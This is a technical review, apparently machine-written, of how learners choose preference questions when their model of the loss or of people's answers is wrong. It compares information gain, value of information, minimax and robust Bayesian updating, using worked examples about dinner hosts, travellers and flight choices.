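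A change of environment can cause trouble even if the features are right. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes a learner that chose questions to reduce its worst possible regret. It could ask about 1,000 combinations of situation and action. It asked nothing about most of them and up to eight questions about each of a few important ones, and it found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions. This is very efficient if the environment stays the same, but if a change makes the other combinations important, the learner has to start almost from scratch.

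*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* makes the same objection to regret in general. Low regret on one set of options doesn't guarantee low regret on another, whereas accurate weights guarantee it on both. If the true weights are u and the learner picks the option that looks best under its estimate û, the regret is at most the error in the weights, ‖u − û‖, times the distance between the features of that option and those of the best one. With an error of 0.1, the regret is therefore at most a tenth of that distance, whatever the options are.

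The paper also shows that the two aims meet if the learner prepares for enough possible options. Suppose it could choose any list of non-negative features with a length of 1, and the weights are scaled to have a length of 1 too. The best option then has the same features as the weights, and the regret from using û is

1 − u·û = ½ ‖u − û‖².

A learner that gets this regret down to 0.005 has found the weights to within 0.1. In this sense, a decision-based learner that might face any options at all should learn everything about the weights.

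Most learners know more about the future than this. Ellis and colleagues compared choosing questions for a known new setting with choosing them for ordinary information gain about the reward's weights. In one simulation, people compared the movements of one make of robot arm, and the learned reward was for another make that would feed a patient. In a second, people compared comments from an online forum for veterinary advice, and the learner had to predict how they would judge the writing in a philosophy forum. Ordinary information gain did worse in both. The researchers expected each version of their method to do best on the measure it was designed for, but on the forum data the version designed to predict people's choices also did best on the measure of how the reward ranks comments. They suggest this may be because the method chooses one question at a time. They compared the learned reward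 with the true one, but did not test how well a robot or a writer would do with it.

If the learner can also choose where to observe people, choosing environments for their information can help it do better in ones it has never seen. Villin and colleagues gave a learner 100 demonstrations and then tested it in 1,000 new environments. When some training environments were much more informative than others, its worst shortfall was 0.126 if it chose environments for their information, 0.196 if it took them in turn and 0.244 if it stayed in one. When the environments were all about equally different, the figures were 0.029, 0.032 and 0.182, so most of the improvement came from seeing several environments and very little from choosing which ones.

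A different planner can also change how much harm an error in the learned reward does. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an upper limit on regret when a planner uses a learned reward in a new environment. The limit is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the planner gives the next step relative to the current one. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99, so that the planner looks about ten times as far ahead, multiplies this factor by ten. The limit is also higher if the planner follows the learned reward more strictly or goes where the learner has little data. Actual regret may be lower than the limit, but the result suggests that a reward that is accurate enough for a short-sighted planner may not be accurate enough for a better one.

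A planner may also be unable to use what the learner finds out. Suppose a booking tool considers only the three cheapest flights. Asking the traveller about the comfort of expensive airlines is then useless, though it would help if the tool compared every flight. Iqbal and Rainforth found a similar effect with trained image classifiers that had to recognise a handwritten digit from noisy measurements. On the smallest budget, Action-BED's own classifier recognised the digit 92.6% of the time from the data Action-BED collected, which was better than any method achieved with the classifiers that had to use the data. But those classifiers did worse on Action-BED's data than on data chosen to suit them.

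### Planning for an uncertain loss

Statisticians have long studied how sensitive Bayesian conclusions are to uncertain inputs, but Huan and colleagues note that there is much less work on how sensitive experimental designs are. A learner who doubts the loss has three main options.

The simplest approach is to average over the losses that might be right. Suppose the host is 99% sure that the harm from nuts is 0.5 but allows a 1% chance that it is 100. The average harm is then about 1.5, which makes the allergy question worth 0.45 and puts it ahead of the drink question. Even a 1 in 500 chance would put it ahead.

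Averaging also works well for the learner with two preferences. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 100-to-1 ratio is reversed. If the learner uses the ratio anyway, its average weighted error is 219, worse than the 202 from the equal split. If it averages the weights first, they become 90.1 and 10.9. It then asks 74% of its questions about the first preference, and the average error falls to 164.

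Iqbal and Rainforth average over decision makers in the same way. In one test, two managers followed different rules and could choose from different candidates. Measurements chosen for the average of the two served them better overall than measurements chosen for either one alone, especially when they had few candidates in common. Averaging can also restore the guarantee that more information doesn't hurt on average, provided that the data don't help predict which rule will apply. But the learner needs probabilities for the losses and has to put the losses on a common scale.

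The second option, minimax, is to prepare for the worst case, which doesn't require probabilities. If the ratio could be 100 to 1 or 1 to 100, the minimax choice is the equal split, with an error of 202 either way. Information gain also leads to the equal split, so it is a sensible precaution for a learner who has no idea which preference matters more. But if the chance of a reversal is only 10%, the equal split gives an average error 23% higher than averaging does.

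The result also depends on whether the learner minimises its worst error or its worst regret, which is how far its error exceeds the minimum possible in each case. Suppose the ratio is either 100 to 1 or 1 to 1. A learner who minimises the worst error prepares only for the first case, because the errors there are so much larger. Its error in the second case is then 12.1, when the minimum is 4. A learner who minimises the worst regret asks 5.5 questions about the first preference for each one about the second. Its errors are 124.7 and 7.7, each 3.7 above the minimum for that case. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) reports the same kind of trade-off on randomly generated problems. Questions chosen to limit regret led to lower worst-case regret but took more computing, while questions chosen to protect the lowest utility led to higher worst-case utility. Neither approach protects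 against a loss or a decision maker that the learner did not include among the possible cases.

The third option is to score each question by its value of information plus a weighted amount of its information gain. With the host's wrong figure, the allergy question scores higher if the weight is more than 0.31 units of value per bit. A weight of 1 would also have kept the right question on top in the original dinner example, where the drink question had more information gain. But the host has to choose the weight, and the method fails if the wrong question scores higher on both measures. For example, if the host enters a harm of 0.5 and the chance of an allergy is 10%, the drink question has both more information gain and more apparent value, so the host won't ask the allergy question whatever the weight.

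A learner with many questions can use a simpler version, dividing some of them equally among the preferences and allocating the rest by its weights. If the learner with two preferences divides a fifth of its questions equally, its error rises from 121 to 127, or by about 5%, when the weights are right and falls from 1,101 to 580 when they are reversed. A learner that thinks a reversal is a serious possibility should divide a larger share equally.

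## When the model of the person's answers is wrong

A learner that doubts the loss can choose questions by information gain instead, but this doesn't help if the likelihood is in doubt, because information gain and decision value both depend on the likelihood. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, point out that an information-based learner uses its model twice, to choose the question and to interpret the answer. A learner that maximises value does the same and then acts on its interpretation.

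### Tired, inconsistent and suggestible people

Some mistakes in the likelihood do little harm to the decision. Suppose the host thinks that guests answer the allergy question correctly 99% of the time, but tired guests get it right only 95% of the time. The chance of an allergy is 10%. After a "no", the host puts that chance at 0.1%, when it is really 0.6%. After a "yes", the host puts it at 92%, when it is really 68%. The host still serves the right dish after either answer, because the believed and true chances are on the same side of 1 in 11, where the best dish changes. The question is worth 8.1 instead of the calculated 8.8. The host would start choosing the wrong dish only if guests were wrong more than 47% of the time.

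Inconsistent answers cause a different problem, because the learner's conclusion depends on which questions it asked. Suppose someone prefers A to B at odds of 2 to 1, B to C at 2 to 1 and C to A at 2 to 1. A learner that uses the Bradley–Terry model and asks only about the first two pairs concludes that the person prefers A to C at 4 to 1. If it asks about all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three options the same reward, which describes someone with no preference among them.

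The way a program presents a question can also sway the answer. If the option shown first gets a bonus of 0.5 in log-odds, a person who likes two options equally picks the first one 62% of the time. A program that always puts the option it currently ranks highest first will keep collecting support for it. Asking more questions reduces the effect of random slips but increases the program's confidence in a systematic error like this one. The remedy is to show the options in random order.

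### A question that never seems worth asking

The learner is in a worse position when the model leaves out something that people care about. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* proves this for two experiments, which we can picture as questions to a traveller. One asks about legroom, and the answer is the unknown value θ plus normal noise. The other compares two flights that match in every feature the model contains, but one leaves at 5 a.m. The model leaves out departure times, so it predicts an average difference of zero, even though the traveller hates early flights.

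After n answers about legroom, let vₙ be the remaining variance of θ and σ² the variance of the noise. The next legroom question carries

½ log₂(1 + vₙ/σ²)

bits. If the prior and the noise both have a variance of 1, the first question carries 0.5 bits, the tenth 0.07 and the hundredth 0.007. The figure never reaches zero, whereas the departure question carries exactly zero bits under the model. A learner that maximises information one question at a time therefore asks about legroom forever. The model is right about legroom, so those answers contain no hint that anything is missing.

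Value of information fails in the same way. Under the model, the answer y to the departure question q₂ is independent of θ, so

p(θ | y, q₂) = p(θ)

for every possible answer. With unchanged beliefs, the learner takes the same action, so the question is worth nothing whatever the loss and reduces none of DeGroot's measures of uncertainty. Planning several questions ahead doesn't help either, since the model treats the answer as useless in combination with others too. A learner that wants to estimate θ with a small squared error will keep asking about legroom, because each answer still reduces the variance slightly. If questions have a price, it will eventually stop, but without having asked about departure times.

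A little doubt about the model can end the deadlock. Suppose the learner assigns a 5% chance to an average difference of 2 between the flights, and seeks information about this difference as well as about legroom. The departure question then provides 0.116 bits of information and becomes the best choice after five questions about legroom. This works only if someone has already thought that departure times might matter.

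*Learning to Outgrow a Theory* instead tests the whole model. The learner records a rival prediction before each answer arrives. It then compares how well these predictions did with the current model's best fit to all the answers together. If the rival predictions did better by a factor of 20, the learner rejects the model. The chance of rejecting a correct model this way is at most 5%.

This test needs a suitable mix of questions. Suppose the model assumes legroom is worth the same on short and long flights, but the true values differ by two standard deviations of the noise. Answers about only short flights, or only long ones, fit the model perfectly. If a share w of the questions is about long flights, the evidence against the model grows by about 2w(1 − w) nats per answer. Rejecting the model takes about six answers if the questions are split evenly, and about 17 if only one in ten is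 about long flights.

In 400 simulated systems that each followed a law missing from the starting model, the method found the correct law within 32 experiments in 89.5% of cases. The success rate was 58% when experiments were chosen because the candidate models predicted different results, and 47% when experiments were spread evenly. When the true law was not on the method's list of possible revisions, the method correctly reported that the list was insufficient 88% of the time, but accepted a wrong law 5.5% of the time. These were physical systems with repeatable behaviour, so the figures don't show how well the method would work on people.

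### Questions that mislead

A wrong likelihood can also make a harmful question look attractive. *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* (Callahan and Catanach, 2026) shows that the experiments ranked as most informative can amplify bias and leave the learner confident of something false.

For example, suppose a guest is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and the host can ask either the guest or the guest's friend. The host thinks the guest will answer correctly 90% of the time. But many guests name whichever drink seems less trouble to make, so guests' answers are right only 60% of the time. The friend is right 75% of the time, as the host believes. The table shows the real effect on the host's beliefs, measured by the change in the logarithmic score.

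| Whom the host asks | Calculated information (bits) | Real change in score (bits) | Calculated value | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest | 0.53 | −0.42 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Friend | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

According to both criteria, the host should ask the guest, but both are wrong. The answer leaves the host with worse beliefs than no answer would, although it still slightly improves the choice of drink.

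If the guests who misreport do so every time, asking three times makes the host 99.9% sure but still right only 60% of the time. The change in score is −2.8 bits. By Blackwell's standard, three answers should be at least as useful as one, but Callahan and Catanach show that this guarantee fails when the model is wrong. Repeating the question doesn't make the drink decision worse, because the host pours whatever the guest named either way.

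High stakes can remove that protection. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a guest has an allergy, half of allergic guests deny it, and the host believes them. The host calculates that asking about allergies is worth 7, but asking actually lowers the expected worth of the dish from 0 to −8.

A question can do harm even when the learner understands it perfectly, if the learner's earlier beliefs are wrong. Kornemann (2026), in *Robustly Non-Harmful Information for Biased Learners*, considers people who also learn from other sources that they misunderstand, and shows that any source can hurt them under some misunderstandings. Suppose a host misreads some gossip and puts the chance that a guest has a nut allergy at 10% when it should be 30%. At 10%, the host still serves the safe dish. Then a weak but accurate test comes back negative, a result 0.8 times as likely for allergic guests as for others.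 The host's estimate falls to 8%, and the host serves nuts, although the chance is really 26%.

*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) proposes two more scores. The first measures the information gained or lost relative to a true model, and the second favours experiments that would expose a faulty model. Callahan and Catanach later gave the first score a theoretical foundation, with axioms that allow for mistakes. But *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* points out that the learner can't calculate this score without a set of models that contains the true one.

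### Trusting every answer less

The maximin method in that paper imagines an adversary who can change how the unknown and the answers are distributed, as long as the result stays within a set distance of the learner's model. The learner chooses the question with the most information in the worst case. The solution also changes how the learner updates its beliefs:

p(θ | y, q) ∝ p(θ) × p(y | θ, q)^α,

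where α is between 0 and 1. A lower α means less trust in the model. With α at 0.5, an answer that would normally count as 9-to-1 evidence counts as 3-to-1. When α is close to 1, the score for a question is roughly its information gain minus a penalty for gains that vary a lot from one answer to another.

In the drink example, setting α to 0.5 reduces the loss from asking the guest from 0.42 bits to 0.05. But the host still asks the guest, because the guest's robust score is 0.32 bits and the friend's is 0.10. Doubting every answer equally limits the harm, but it doesn't help the host identify whose answers are unreliable.

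The robust method's measured benefits varied. In a simulated regression where the noise had more extreme values than the model assumed, it reduced the error only from 0.257 to 0.247. Choosing measurements at random gave an error of 0.682 with ordinary updating, so choosing them well mattered far more than guarding against the wrong noise. In a simulated trial that divided 100 people between two versions of a product, the error in the estimated success rates fell from 0.106 to 0.071. However, the design with the lowest error put all 100 people in one group, which wouldn't suit a company that wanted to compare the versions. The paper lists as limitations that the method may be too cautious, that α is hard to set, and that the method doesn't plan a series of experiments.

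Barlas and colleagues replace the likelihood with a loss that can give suspicious answers less influence. Their score for choosing questions, the *Gibbs expected information gain*, also gives those answers less weight. In their preference task, a simulated person used a sliding scale to compare ten pairs of baskets of goods. The table shows the error in predicting the person's answers when the model was right, when 40% of answers were corrupted, and when the model had the wrong noise level.

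| Choice of questions and updating | Model right | Corrupted answers | Wrong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, ordinary updating | 0.144 | 0.205 | 0.346 |
| Information gain, robust updating | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.354 |
| Random, robust updating | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.354 |
| Gibbs information gain, robust updating | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.322 |

With corrupted answers, the Gibbs method's lead over random questions was well within the margin of error. Ordinary information gain did worse than random questions even when it used the same robust updating. The evidence here is therefore stronger for interpreting answers cautiously than for the new way of choosing questions.

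Caution can also make predictions worse when the model is right. In a drug-testing task with a correct model, the robust method's predictions were about three times as far from the truth as the standard method's (0.35 against 0.11). When half the measurements were corrupted, the robust method's predictions were closer to the truth (0.37 against 0.52). Barlas and colleagues tested outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, but not features missing from the model, such as the departure time.

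### Planning with a different model

A third repair uses one model to plan the questions and another to analyse the answers. In the main example in *Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model*, a scientist can make 16 measurements and will analyse them by fitting a curve with ten coefficients to three variables. The scientist plans the measurements with a more flexible model, in which every combination of the variables can have its own average response.

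The usual D-optimal design measures 16 different combinations once each, whereas the new design measures only ten and repeats some of them. Repeats show how noisy the responses are even if the curve is wrong. The new design is 85% as efficient as the best one by the usual criterion, while the usual design is only 7% as efficient by the new criterion. The new design therefore loses little efficiency if the curve is right and is very useful if the flexible model is closer to the truth. The equivalent for preferences is to ask someone the same question twice, ideally far enough apart that they don't just repeat what they remember saying.

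The best precaution depends on the suspected error. In another example, about the speed of a chemical reaction, allowing for errors in the curve meant spreading measurements more evenly over the range rather than repeating more of them.

### Is information gain the safer choice?

Choosing questions by information gain can favor the ones that the model describes worst, because a question scores highly when the model overestimates how reliable its answer will be. The guest in the drink example scored highly for this reason.

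Questions about extreme cases carry a similar risk. Suppose a traveller would pay 30 to save the first hour of a journey and 10 for each further hour, but the model assumes that every hour is worth the same. Under this model, one question about a ten-hour saving is as informative as a hundred questions about a one-hour saving. The traveller would pay 120 for ten hours, so the learner concludes that an hour is worth 12. A learner that maximises value makes the same mistake even if it will only book flights that differ by an hour, because the model implies that the ten-hour question is the best way to learn about those too.

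The mistake does harm only when the faster flight costs between 12 and 30 more. If it costs 5 more, the learner correctly books it, and if it costs 50 more, the learner correctly refuses. The best argument for judging questions by the decision is that many errors in belief don't change the action. Wilde and colleagues' regret method also did well in simulation, although it used the wrong model of people's mistakes.

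The argument is weaker if the decision is fragile. Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, give the example of a doctor who chooses a treatment using a cholesterol reading that may vary. They found that ordinary decision-focused methods can quickly lead to confidence in a choice that a small change would overturn. Their version selects for information about which treatment has the best worst-case outcome within a chosen range of readings, and its decisions were more stable in tests. But the doctor has to specify the uncertain variable and its range, and a treatment chosen for the worst case may be worse than another at the actual reading.

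None of these experiments compares plain information gain with plain value of information under the same wrong likelihood. Arguments that one or the other is safer therefore rest mostly on examples, which favour the decision-based learner when the same action is best over a wide range of beliefs.

### Easy questions and random questions

Easy questions make a learner less dependent on a precise model of people's mistakes. A bias of 0.5 in log-odds can raise the probability of choosing one of two evenly balanced options from 50% to 62%, but it changes a 95% probability by at most three points. However, a question is often easy because the options are far apart, as in the ten-hour example, and then the learner relies more on the model's assumption that every hour counts the same. The safest easy questions have a clear answer and still resemble the choices the person will face.

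An easy question can also be used to check the model. If one flight is cheaper, faster and more comfortable than another, the model may predict that the traveller will choose it 99% of the time. The question scores low on both criteria because the answer is nearly certain. But suppose the traveller picks the other flight in three out of ten such questions. If the model were right, this would happen in only about one in 9,000 sets of ten questions, so either the traveller is not paying attention or the model is missing something.

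Random questions can catch problems nobody thought to check for. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* reserves a tenth of its selection weight for exploring the whole range of experiments. Suppose the learner with two questions chooses between them at random one time in ten and otherwise asks about legroom. It will ask about departure times about once in 20 questions. If the real difference is twice the standard deviation of the noise, four such answers will average about four standard errors from zero, so the learner should detect the problem after roughly 80 questions. That is slow for a short survey but not for a company that collects thousands of comparisons.

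The learner has to compare these answers with the model's predictions, because updating on them under the faulty model would not change the learner's beliefs about θ. Random questions are especially good for this because they show how well the model predicts over the whole pool, whereas questions chosen by either criterion can miss the places where it fails. The pool must still contain a question that would reveal the missing feature. If the two flights in every pair leave at the same time of day, no choice of questions will show that the traveller hates early departures.
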